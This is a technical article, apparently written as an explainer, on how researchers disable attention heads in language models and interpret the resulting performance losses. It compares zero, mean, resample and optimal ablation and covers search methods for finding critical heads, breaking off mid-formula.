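# Removing a few attention heads from a language model: what large effects show about where functions are located

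## Attention heads, their removal, and three explanations of a large effect

Head ablation means disabling one or more attention heads in a language model and measuring how the model's output changes. An attention head is one of many small parallel units that copy information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is currently processing. Researchers use ablation to learn which parts of a model a given ability depends on. Most heads can be removed, singly or even in large numbers, with little effect. A few matter much more, and without them a model may lose half its score on a task or start repeating one phrase.

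A large loss of ability after removing a few attention heads has three possible explanations. The most natural one, which is sometimes correct, is that the ability was located in those heads. The heads may instead have supplied something the ability needs, as a power supply does for a radio. Or the ability may draw on hundreds of components, in which case it can fail when one of them is missing. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know what a head adds to the computation and what its removal takes away.

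### What a head adds to the computation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and uses these vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this computation runs through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and only these heads move information between token positions. The MLP part transforms the vector at each position separately.

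The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: it is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers so far have added. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), slightly adapted, the stream $x$ at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

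$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_t^{\ell j} + m_t^{\ell}.$$

The sum is over the heads in the layer. Head $j$ adds the vector $a_t^{\ell j}$, and the MLP adds the last term.

Each head builds its output in a fixed order. From the stream at the current position it computes a query vector $q_t$. From the stream at every position $i$ up to and including the current one it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. All three are products of the stream with weight matrices that belong to the attention layer. The match between query and key sets the weight that position $i$ receives, the head averages the values with those weights, and a last matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the stream:

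$$a_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i\Big) W_O, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. Both formulas leave out normalisation and the encoding of word order. In the sentence "Marie washed the cup because it was dirty", a head at "it" might put most of its weight on "cup" and so copy information about the cup into the stream at "it".

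Each attention head adds a separate term to the residual stream, so an experimenter can remove one head without changing the others in that layer. Every later head and MLP computes from the altered stream, and these computations include softmax and other non-linear steps, so the effect of removing two heads may not equal the sum of their individual effects. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that this lets researchers measure any one component's direct contribution to the prediction. Ablation measures that direct contribution together with all the effects that pass through later components.

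### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the input. The simplest replacement is zero. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, follow the usual procedure: they choose a set $S$ of heads, set the output of each to zero at every token position just before the output matrix, leave all other weights alone and do no retraining. If $M$ is the intact model and $M_{\setminus S}$ the model without those heads, the loss on a task $T$ is

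$$\Delta_T(S) = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M_{\setminus S}).$$

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, lists other replacements for a component's output. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output, resample ablation inserts its output on some other input, and optimal ablation inserts whichever constant harms the model's performance least.

A component is necessary for a function if the function fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, connect necessity with ablation, the removal of a component. To test sufficiency, a researcher can leave only that component active or use patching, which means copying a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another. A component can easily have one property without the other. *A Theory of Conditional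 Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that when several components each carry enough of a signal, patching any one of them can flip the model's decision, while removing any one of them changes nothing. Each of these components is therefore sufficient, but none is necessary. Conversely, a component is necessary but not sufficient if the function fails without it but also requires other components.

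*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and inputs tested, partly because a redundant pathway can make a component look dispensable even though the model uses it. "Necessary" is therefore shorthand for something like "necessary on this dataset, when the output is replaced with zero". This qualification matters most for global functions, which are capabilities or properties that appear across many kinds of input, such as fluency, refusal of harmful requests, or in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). A drop on one benchmark is weak evidence about any of these.

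### The pruning studies of 2019

Two studies from 2019 showed that transformers can still work after many of their attention heads are removed. Both examined how many heads a trained model needs, rather than trying to locate abilities as current research does, and both used models much smaller than today's.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took two trained models. The first translated English into French and had three attention mechanisms, each with six layers of 16 heads: one inside the encoder, which processes the source sentence; one inside the decoder, which produces the translation; and one between them, through which the decoder draws on the source. The second was BERT, a model trained to fill in blanked-out words, with 12 layers of 12 heads and fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They multiplied each head's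 output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, equal to one for an intact head and zero for a removed one, so that the attention output became

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(\mathbf{x}, q) = \sum_h \xi_h\, \mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x}, q),$$

and they did no retraining.

They began by removing one head at a time. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between a machine translation and a human one. Among the 96 heads of encoder self-attention, only eight changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and removing four of those eight raised it. No single removal moved the score by more than 0.53. (With 96 tests at their threshold of p < 0.01, chance alone would yield about one significant result.)

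Next they reduced each layer in turn to its single best head. In BERT, accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point, and no drop was statistically significant. Most layers of the translation model could also be reduced to one head with little loss. But in the last layer of attention between encoder and decoder, keeping only the best head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points. When they chose the head on one test set and measured the loss on another, so that the selection could not bias the result in the head's favor, the loss for that layer was 18.89 points.

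Finally, they removed heads from the whole network in order of estimated importance. They estimated a head's importance by the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to $\xi_h$, which measures how much the model's error changes when the head is turned down slightly. Removing up to about 20% of the heads in the translation model, or about 40% in BERT, caused no noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

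Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reported more dramatic results with a different method. Their main model translated English into Russian and had 48 heads in each of the same three attention mechanisms. They attached a learnable gate to every head and continued training with a penalty that approximated the number of open gates (the $L_0$ norm). Raising the penalty closed more gates. On one standard corpus, pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On a corpus of film subtitles, pruning all but four encoder heads lowered it by 0.25.

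The heads that survived pruning had recognisable functions. Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had identified positional heads, which attend to a neighbouring token; syntactic heads, which link words such as a verb and its object; and a head in the first layer that points to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 encoder heads left, all these functions were still present. With heavier pruning, some of them "drifted"; for example, positional heads began to track syntax as well.

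Voita and colleagues let the encoder adjust as it lost heads and froze the decoder so that functions could not move there, whereas Michel and colleagues tested a finished model without retraining it. When Voita and colleagues gated all three attention mechanisms at once, they could remove about 60% of the 144 heads with a loss of roughly 0.24 BLEU. That is three times the share that Michel and colleagues could remove from their translation model. The languages and model sizes differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the lower figure is the relevant precedent for ablating heads without retraining.

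*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of a model that depends on a few heads. Setting five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to zero lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 78.5% to 30.1%. Those five heads are 0.5% of the total. Across the paper's six models, five heads would be between 0.3% and 1% of the total, and "a few" in this literature usually means a share of about that size. In one of the 48-head encoders of 2019, five heads would have been about a tenth of the total.

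Removing heads can also improve performance, as the four whose removal improved the French translations suggested. Nguyen and colleagues searched for sets of at most three heads whose removal helps, and in one case raised a small model's accuracy on arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5%. They add that ablation measures the effect of an intervention but does not show what the removed heads compute. The interpretation of a large loss in performance depends on what those heads compute.

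### Three explanations of a large loss

The first explanation is localised encoding. The heads compute the function, or carry the information that constitutes it, so removing them removes the function. This is a stronger claim than that the model needs the heads. It implies that someone who understood the heads would understand how the model performs the function, and that an engineer could remove or strengthen the function by changing them. The syntactic heads in the translation encoders make this explanation somewhat plausible, since a head that reliably links verbs to their objects performs an identifiable operation. But such heads usually perform one narrow operation, and a global function such as fluency would be much broader than anything they suggest five heads could encode.

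A second possibility is that the heads are a support component, which many functions need but which computes none of them. It might keep the numbers in the residual stream within their normal range, or pass on generic information that almost every later layer uses. Removing it damages the target function along with many others. Bair and colleagues found heads that roughly fit this description, which they call universal heads. The layer whose removal did so much damage in the French translation model may be an older case. The decoder gets information about the source sentence only through encoder-decoder attention, so removing heads there harms everything that depends on the source, whether or not the layer performs any particular translation skill.

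Another explanation is brittle circuitry, in which many components share the function but are arranged so that a single removal disables it. This can happen in two ways, which have different consequences for the experimenter.

One is a broken chain. A stripped-down example from the *Primer* makes the algebra visible. Take two layers with one head each, ignore the attention weights, and let each head simply multiply the stream by a matrix, $W_1$ and then $W_2$. The first layer gives $x^1 = x + W_1 x$, the second gives $x^1 + W_2 x^1$, and the output expands to

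$$x + W_1 x + W_2 x + W_2 W_1 x.$$

The last term exists only because the second head processes what the first one wrote, so deleting either head removes it. If a function depends on that term, ablation will show that each head is necessary, though neither can produce the term alone. Real models contain such pairs. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because the second-layer head relies on information that a first-layer head has moved to the right position. In a full-sized model the chain can run through many layers, and the head that an ablation identifies may be only its bottleneck.

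The other way is unfamiliar input. During training, the later layers adapt to a residual stream that contains every head's output at its typical size and direction. Replacing one of those outputs with zero can create a stream that never occurs in normal operation. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that zero ablation may introduce such artificial disruptions, and Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, discuss the same danger under the name "distribution shift". Normalisation can spread the disturbance, because most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it. Deleting one large term therefore changes the relative size of all the others. Part of the measured loss then comes from the unfamiliar input, and the head's information may have mattered little.

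If removing the heads breaks a chain, by contrast, the model does use those heads for the function, but it remains unclear how much of the function they contain. In borderline cases, the answer depends on definitions. If the removed heads include most of the links in the chain and nothing else in the model does comparable work, "a chain" and "a localised function" begin to describe the same thing.

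### How redundancy and brittleness coexist

A model can tolerate the loss of most heads but fail when it loses a few if some of its parts are more redundant than others. Suppose a function takes three steps in sequence. Six heads can each perform the first step, only one can perform the second, and three can each perform the third. An experimenter who removes these ten heads one at a time will find that only removing the second-step head stops the function. This doesn't show that the function is located in that head, which performs only one of the three steps, or that the other nine are irrelevant, since removing all three third-step heads would also stop the function. Kadem and Zheng make this last point in general terms. When two components do the same work, each looks unimportant when removed alone, and only removing both shows that they matter.

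Theoretical work suggests why trained models might take this form. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified attention model with $H$ heads, trained on data containing a known number $F$ of hidden features. For two modified versions of softmax, training gives each feature roughly one specialised head, and about $H - F$ heads can be removed without serious loss. With 16 heads and five features, 11 heads would be expendable, and removing any of the other five would hurt performance. The model is tiny, and its pruning procedure rescales the output after each removal, unlike ordinary ablation. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives a different but compatible argument. Spreading a fixed number of key dimensions over several heads reduces interference between the relations the model must represent, until each head becomes too small. This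 trade-off predicts both specialised heads and a range of safe pruning.

Some evidence suggests that the division between important and unimportant heads arises during training, presumably as some heads take over functions from others. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning at successive stages of training on a smaller German-to-English model. In the first two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of heads and keep 85 to 90% of the score.

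Larger removals show a similar contrast. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing heads at random with zeroing them in order of SHAP values, scores that divide the credit for an output among the components. Random removal caused a gradual decline in performance, while removing the heads with the most extreme scores caused a sudden collapse past a threshold. In a model with three billion parameters, the threshold was 200 heads with positive scores for one prediction task and 400 for another. The mathematics result involved only a handful of heads, so this finding is relevant to how redundancy runs out but is only weak evidence about single critical heads. It also shows that performance can stay stable through the first hundred removals and still fall during the next hundred.

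### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations predict a large loss, but they predict different results from further experiments. Four kinds of follow-up distinguish them best. Selectivity tests measure how far an ablation harms the target function while sparing others. Varying the replacement value tests whether the loss depends on the head's missing information or on an unusual replacement. Tests for compensation, or self-repair, check whether later components change in ways that offset part of the damage. Sufficiency tests check whether the chosen heads, or their outputs, can produce the function. The expectations in the table below follow from the definitions. The two forms of brittle circuitry have separate rows because they differ.

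| Explanation | Selectivity | Replacement value | Compensation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised encoding | High, and stable across datasets and formats that call on the same function | Loss persists under any replacement that lacks the head's information | Little, unless the model holds a second copy of the function | Heads, or their outputs, can produce the function on new inputs, given generic machinery |
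| Support component | Low: many tasks decline together, and text may degenerate | Loss shrinks if the head's usual output is nearly constant, and persists if it varies with the input | Any recovery extends to many tasks at once | Heads keep the model running but cannot produce the target function |
| Brittle circuitry: broken chain | Often high, but sensitive to the wording or format of the prompt | Loss persists | Partial and uneven, where alternative routes exist | Heads fail alone; patching their output may work while the rest of the chain is intact |
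| Brittle circuitry: unfamiliar input | Unpredictable, often broad | Loss shrinks under mean, resample or optimal ablation | Later components may add to the damage instead of offsetting it | Heads fail to produce the function |

Selectivity is the easiest of the four to measure and to over-interpret. A high value is evidence that the heads are not a support component, but it can result from either localised encoding or a broken chain that other tasks do not use. A low value is ambiguous too. Removing heads that encode reasoning used in mathematics, programming and law would harm performance in all three, so on a set of benchmarks these heads might look like a support component.

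The replacement test also has a limitation, because it cannot distinguish unfamiliar input from the removal of a support component that supplies a constant. If the performance loss nearly disappears when the head's output is replaced with its average instead of zero, the head's variation from input to input contributed little to the task, which is consistent with both explanations. The two are closely related, since a model can come to depend on a steady value precisely because that value is always there. They differ over whether the constant does something useful or its absence merely disrupts later layers. Telling them apart requires examining what later layers do with the constant.

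Compensation complicates every row because it reduces the measured effect. A function might be located in five heads and still survive their removal if a later head takes over. The experimenter would then see a small loss and might wrongly rule out localised encoding. A large loss shows that any compensation was inadequate, but not that other heads lacked the information.

The result of a sufficiency test depends heavily on the form of the test. If nearly everything except the chosen heads is removed, even a function that is truly localised in those heads could fail, because the model still needs its MLPs and other heads to read the question and write the answer. Patching is more lenient. A head that only relays a result computed earlier can pass, because its output contains that result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that published work often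 finds that intervening on some components changes behaviour, then claims that those components are the mechanism, when other pathways might do as well. It recommends testing sufficiency and necessity together.

Different explanations may apply to different heads in a set of five. One head may perform a step of the calculation, another may supply something that every task needs, and a third may have been included because of noise in the search. Removing all five at once measures only their combined effect, including any interactions, so the predictions are easiest to apply when experimenters test heads singly and in pairs before testing the whole group.

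## Choosing what replaces a removed head

Every later layer takes as input a sum that includes the head's output, so an experimenter who removes the head has to decide what to put in its place. Zero is a neutral replacement only if the head's output is usually close to zero. Some heads output a large, nearly constant vector whatever the text. For these heads, the choice of replacement can change the measured effect by a large factor and change which head appears to matter most.

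### The average and the variation

Write $a(x)$ for a head's output on input $x$. It splits into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + v(x), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[a(X)].$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of texts, and $v(x)$ is the variation around that average. Only $v(x)$ can carry information about which of those texts the model is reading, because $\mu$ is the same for all of them. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $v(x)$.

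A toy example shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Suppose a head writes 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, regardless of the right answer. Another component adds 3 when the right answer to a question is "yes" and subtracts 3 when it is "no". A later layer answers "yes" if the sum exceeds 10. In the intact model the sum is 12 or 14 for "yes" and 6 or 8 for "no", so every answer is correct. Replacing the head's output with zero makes the sum 3 or −3, so the model answers "no" to everything. If half the questions have the answer "yes", accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the level of chance, even though the head carried no information about the answer. Replacing the output with its average of 10 makes the sum 13 or 7, and every answer is still correct.

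Now suppose the head itself carries the answer, outputting 11 for "yes" and 9 for "no", and the other component is absent. Zeroing the head again gives 50% accuracy. This time mean ablation does too, because the head's mean output of 10 does not exceed the threshold of 10. An experimenter who only zeroes heads would therefore record the same drop in accuracy for a head that supplies a fixed offset and for a head that carries the answer.

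### Four replacement values

Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's output on input $x$, and $M(x; r)$ its output when $r$ replaces the head's output. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the replacement "total ablation" if $r$ is statistically independent of $x$. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total ablations.

Zero ablation computes

$$M_{\text{zero}}(x) = M(x; 0).$$

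Replacing a head's output with zeros requires no reference data. It has the same effect as deleting the head from the model, which makes it the right test for pruning. Because it measures dependence on everything the head writes, including any constant, a large loss doesn't establish that the head's information mattered.

Mean ablation computes

$$M_{\text{mean}}(x) = M(x; \mu).$$

Replacing a head's output with its average shows whether the head's response to the particular input matters when later layers still receive its usual contribution. The result depends on which texts are averaged. Suppose a head writes one vector throughout arithmetic problems and a different one in all other text. Averaging over arithmetic problems gives the arithmetic vector, so inserting that average changes nothing on those problems, even if the head's function is to mark the text as arithmetic. An average over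 mixed text would remove that mark. This is a serious problem when studying global functions, because a head's output may vary more between tasks than within one.

The average can also be a value that the head never produces. For example, if a head writes +10 for plural subjects and −10 for singular ones, its average is zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found attention neurons (single coordinates of a head's output, before the output matrix) that behave similarly, with values clustered around two nonzero peaks. They proposed "peak ablation", which inserts the most common value instead of the average.

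Resample ablation computes

$$M_{\text{res}}(x) = M(x; a(X')),$$

where $X'$ is another input, drawn at random from the same set. The experimenter averages the loss over many draws. The inserted value is always one that the head really produces, but it can carry false information. Li and Janson give the case of a model that chooses between two labels by reading one component. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of one half, at a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. Resampling therefore shows what happens when the head's output belongs to the wrong input, which can be worse than having no information.

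Counterfactual ablation replaces a head's output with its output on an input that matches the original in all but one respect, such as the names in a sentence. Because the rest of the text is the same, the replacement still carries information about the original input, so Li and Janson class the method as a partial ablation. It is well suited to following one piece of information through the model. But it requires constructing matched inputs, and for a broad capability such as fluency it is hard to say what would count as a match.

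Optimal ablation inserts the constant that does the least harm:

$$M_{\text{opt}}(x) = M(x; a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_r \, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X; r),\, M(X)\big)\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. No formula gives the best constant $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent. They prove that no other total ablation has a lower expected loss. A random replacement that is independent of the input has an expected loss equal to an average of the losses from constant replacements, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Optimal ablation thus estimates how closely the rest of the model, with its weights fixed, could reproduce the original predictions without any information from the head. The mean would be the best constant if the later computation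 were linear and the loss were squared error, but transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

This definition compares the model's predictions after removal with the intact model's predictions, not with the correct answers, so a removal that improves accuracy still counts as a loss. The constant comes from the task under study, so it can preserve the head's signal about which task this is, just as a task-specific average can. On a narrow dataset, it might also favour the most common answer. Fitting the constant on one set of prompts and testing it on a more varied set reduces this risk.

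The split into average and variation also shows how far each simple replacement moves the residual stream. If $V = \mathbb{E}\|v(X)\|^2$ is the size of the variation, the expected squared distance between the original output and its replacement is

$$\text{zero: } \|\mu\|^2 + V, \qquad \text{mean: } V, \qquad \text{resample: } 2V.$$

If a head writes 9 or 11 equally often, the mean squared change in its output is 101 under zero ablation, 1 under mean ablation and 2 under resampling. Later layers may ignore a large change and react to a small one, so a larger change does not always do more harm. Still, when a head's average output is close to zero, zero and mean ablation should have nearly the same effect, and resampling should disturb the model more than either.

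### Damage from the replacement itself

Replacing a head's output can harm the model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat one input as if it were another or create a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Researchers who want to know what a head contributes are usually interested only in deletion.

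Zeroing a head whose average output is large gives the later layers a residual stream unlike any in training, and normalisation exaggerates the difference. For example, a stream might have two coordinates, 10 from the head and 3 from everything else. Rescaling the stream to length one makes the second coordinate about 0.29. If the head's 10 is replaced with zero, rescaling makes the second coordinate 1, so later layers receive a value about three and a half times its usual size, even though it was 3 before rescaling in both cases.

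Kadem and Zheng describe mean ablation as a partial remedy because it reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the risk of activations that never occur in normal operation. Li and Janson point out that a model's components determine one another so closely that almost any intervention creates a combination of activations that wouldn't normally occur. In their view, an unfamiliar combination is harmless if later layers process it as they would have processed the original, so the goal should be to minimise misleading effects rather than unfamiliarity itself.

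One could also train a model with dropout, which switches off random components during training, so that its later layers learn to treat zero as "no information". Zero ablation would then be a fair test of that model, but the results would describe a different model from the one trained without dropout. Dropout also encourages redundant copies of the model's computations, and Li and Janson expect it to make functions harder to localise.

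### How much the choice changes the result

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, by ablating each of these 156 components separately. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone; the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The average loss fell proportionally more, from 0.0584 under zero ablation to 0.0035 under optimal ablation. Components with large effects dominate that average, so the loss fell for important components too.

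The choice of replacement also changed the order of importance. Li and Janson considered counterfactual ablation, which used other names in place of Mary and John, the best of the earlier methods, and they measured how closely each alternative reproduced its ranking. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal. These figures come from one small model and one artificial task, so they cannot be used to convert results between methods in other models.

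Li and Janson attribute the whole excess over the optimal loss to spoofing, since the optimal constant withholds the same information and does less harm. That follows from their definitions, but the term can be misleading. In the toy example, all the loss from zeroing would count as spoofing, even though the later layer does rely on the 10. A researcher can ignore that loss when studying what the head communicates, but needs it when looking for support components.

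Zero ablation and mean ablation can also rank different heads first. An informal experiment on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, was used to find the head behind a feature that responds to repeated words. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the residual stream into many separately measurable parts. Zero ablation clearly singled out head 3, whose removal cut the feature's activity by 57%. Mean ablation of the same head raised the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation, a 14% rise, came from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed. Head 3 plausibly adds a steady amount to the feature on all these prompts, which zeroing removes. These results come from a single run, so they don't show how often the ranking changes, and they measure the feature's activity rather than success on a task.

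In other cases the methods give similar results. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components, each within a single layer, and tested them on factual recall. The first MLP layer ranked highest under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in values from other inputs, although the size of the effects depended on the method. Removing the five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B caused a loss that was only slightly smaller under mean ablation than under zero ablation.

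Pochinkov and colleagues' main experiment shows why mean and zero replacement may often agree for ordinary components but not for exceptional ones. They replaced randomly chosen attention neurons in several models. In Mistral 7B, an open language model, replacing half of the attention neurons lowered next-token accuracy from 60% to 50% with the mean and to 48% with zero. Resampling from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. The distance formulas predict this pattern when averages are near zero, and most of the neurons they plotted had values centred near zero. But a random selection contains few of the neurons with large averages, while a search for the heads that do the most damage when zeroed is likely to select heads that contain them.

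A zeroing result therefore needs a second measurement before anyone interprets it as a loss of information. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads in two reasoning models. In the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing heads associated with trivia questions reduced the scores on three mathematics tests and a science test to exactly zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing heads found the same way left two scores slightly lower and two higher. The small model may have failed because mathematics and science depend on information from those heads, or because it cannot run without some constant they supply. Mean ablation of the same heads would help distinguish between these explanations.

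### Where to insert the replacement

The formulas assume that the replacement affects one head and nothing else, and a common programming shortcut breaks that assumption. If $z_h$ is the weighted average of values that head $h$ computes, the attention part of a layer outputs

$$\sum_h z_h W_O^{(h)},$$

where $W_O^{(h)}$ is that head's share of the output matrix. To remove head $h$, the experimenter must replace $z_h$ before the multiplication. After it, every coordinate of the result contains contributions from all the heads, so zeroing a block of coordinates removes a slice of each. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two procedures on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The effects of the individual heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. This error can do more damage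 to a study than any choice between zero and mean.

The names of these methods are not standard. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), "zero ablation" sets a head's attention scores to minus infinity, and "mean ablation" sets them to their mean. If all the scores take the same value, the head no longer weights some tokens more than others, but it still copies an average of the current text into the residual stream, so its output retains information about the input. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which quantity each one replaced.

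The choice of replacement also depends on token position. Li and Janson compute a separate average for each position, from 20,000 samples. When prompts differ in length, only the longest ones reach the last positions, and an average over a single prompt would give the model back that prompt's own value, so they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. When they zero a head's output, they leave the first position unchanged. In their setup, that position holds the same padding token for every input, so it carries no information, and heads often attend to it when nothing else in the text matches. In many models, it also holds extremely large values known as massive activations.

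### Direct, indirect and total effects

Even with a suitable replacement in the right place, an ablation mixes two routes from the head to the prediction: the direct one through the residual stream and the indirect one through later components. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe how to separate these routes. Let $a$ be the head's original output at the position where the model makes its prediction, $\tilde a$ the replacement, and $R(r)$ the final residual stream when the head writes $r$ and all later components respond. The experimenter computes the prediction from one of three streams:

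$$\text{total: } R(\tilde a), \qquad \text{direct: } R(a) - a + \tilde a, \qquad \text{indirect: } R(\tilde a) - \tilde a + a.$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter runs the model normally and replaces the head's output only at the end, so the replacement doesn't affect any later component. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter lets the replacement affect the later components, then restores the head's own term. Subtracting $R(a)$ from each expression shows that the direct and indirect changes add up exactly to the total change in the stream. They need not add up to the total change in the loss, because normalisation and softmax come afterwards.

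Gould and colleagues applied this to a head in Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They took the cases in ordinary text where ablating the head made predictions worse, and calculated what share of the added loss fell on prompts that called for a next item. With mean ablation, the share was 38% for the direct effect, 27% for the total effect and 6.5% for the indirect effect. With resampling, the shares were 33%, 30% and 5.8%. The shares differed far more between the direct and indirect effects than between the two replacement methods. The head therefore appears to promote the next item mostly by writing it directly into the output. The shares do not measure how large the indirect effect was overall, only how little of it concerned sequences.

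Removing a head changes the residual stream, which can indirectly affect the output by altering the values later heads copy or the positions they attend to. *Pattern-preserving ablation*, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), blocks changes in the positions they attend to. The experimenter first runs the intact model and saves every attention pattern. In a second run, the experimenter replaces the head's output with zero and the later heads' patterns with the saved ones. Later heads still copy altered values, but from the same positions as before. In ordinary, full ablation, they also recompute their patterns.

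Freezing the attention patterns keeps a disturbance from scattering attention across the text, which makes the result easier to interpret, but it also hides a real function. An induction head depends on an earlier head to find the right place to copy from. With frozen patterns, it would still attend to that place after the earlier head was removed, so the earlier head would seem nearly useless. The difference between the full and pattern-preserving results therefore roughly measures how much of a head's effect comes from steering later attention. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that the two versions gave similar results in small models, but they measured how well the models predict human reading times, which may depend less on such steering than a retrieval task does.

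### Matching the replacement to the claim

The right replacement depends on the sentence the experimenter hopes to write at the end.

| Claim | Suitable ablation |
|---|---|
| The head can be deleted without harm | Zero, on every task that matters |
| The head's response to the input matters for the task | Mean, with the average taken over broad text |
| One specific piece of information passes through the head | Counterfactual, with matched inputs |
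| The rest of the model cannot make up for the head's missing information | Optimal, tested on prompts not used to fit the constant |
| The head works by steering later attention | Full and pattern-preserving, compared |

Zero ablation alone cannot show that a function is located in certain heads, because that is a claim about the information the heads carry. Supporting such a claim requires at least mean ablation. Optimal ablation is a stricter test, and it is worth the extra computation once the search has narrowed to a few heads. For a group of heads, the constants that replace their outputs have to be fitted together, because the best constant for one head depends on what the others output.

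Differences between the methods' results help show why removing a head does harm. If zeroing does much harm and the mean does little, the head may be a support component, or zeroing may have given later layers an unfamiliar input. If resampling does much more harm than the mean, false information is probably misleading the model. If the mean does harm and the optimal constant does not, either the average was an unusual value or the fitted constant has kept something useful about the task. If a broad average does harm and a task-specific one does not, the head probably gives later layers information about the current task.

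If removing a head causes a large loss under every replacement method, the information it carries matters, though the head may be only one step in a longer computation. If the methods rank different heads first, the top heads on each list are only candidates for the most important one.

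## Finding the heads and comparing them with controls

After choosing a replacement value, an experimenter has to decide which heads to replace. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B make about nine trillion possible sets of five, far too many to test. Experimenters therefore use search shortcuts, any of which can miss heads that matter. Searching for the largest drop also biases the result, because some heads will look important by luck. Controls show how much of a drop comes from the particular heads and how much would follow from removing any heads.

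### Testing heads one at a time

In the simplest search, the experimenter removes each head in turn, records the score and puts the head back. As Kadem and Zheng note, a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads needs $L \times H$ evaluations, or 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B. The experimenter then removes together the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage. This method misses heads that compensate for each other's removal.

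Greedy search partly solves that problem. It removes the head whose loss does the most damage, keeps it out, and tests all the remaining heads again. If another head was compensating for the first, removing that head now does more damage. Five rounds in Llama 3.1 8B take about 5,120 evaluations. Greedy search can still miss a pair of heads that matter only jointly, because removing either one alone does too little damage for it to be selected in the first round.

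### Removing random groups of heads

Bair and colleagues cut the cost to a few hundred evaluations or fewer by borrowing from compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from a small number of measurements. They remove a random group of heads, measure the model's accuracy, and repeat with other groups. A regression then estimates which heads best explain the low scores. Let $s_{ih}$ be 1 if run $i$ removes head $h$ and 0 otherwise. The model for the accuracy $y_i$ in that run is

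$$y_i = b + \sum_{h=1}^{N} s_{ih}\,\beta_h + \varepsilon_i.$$

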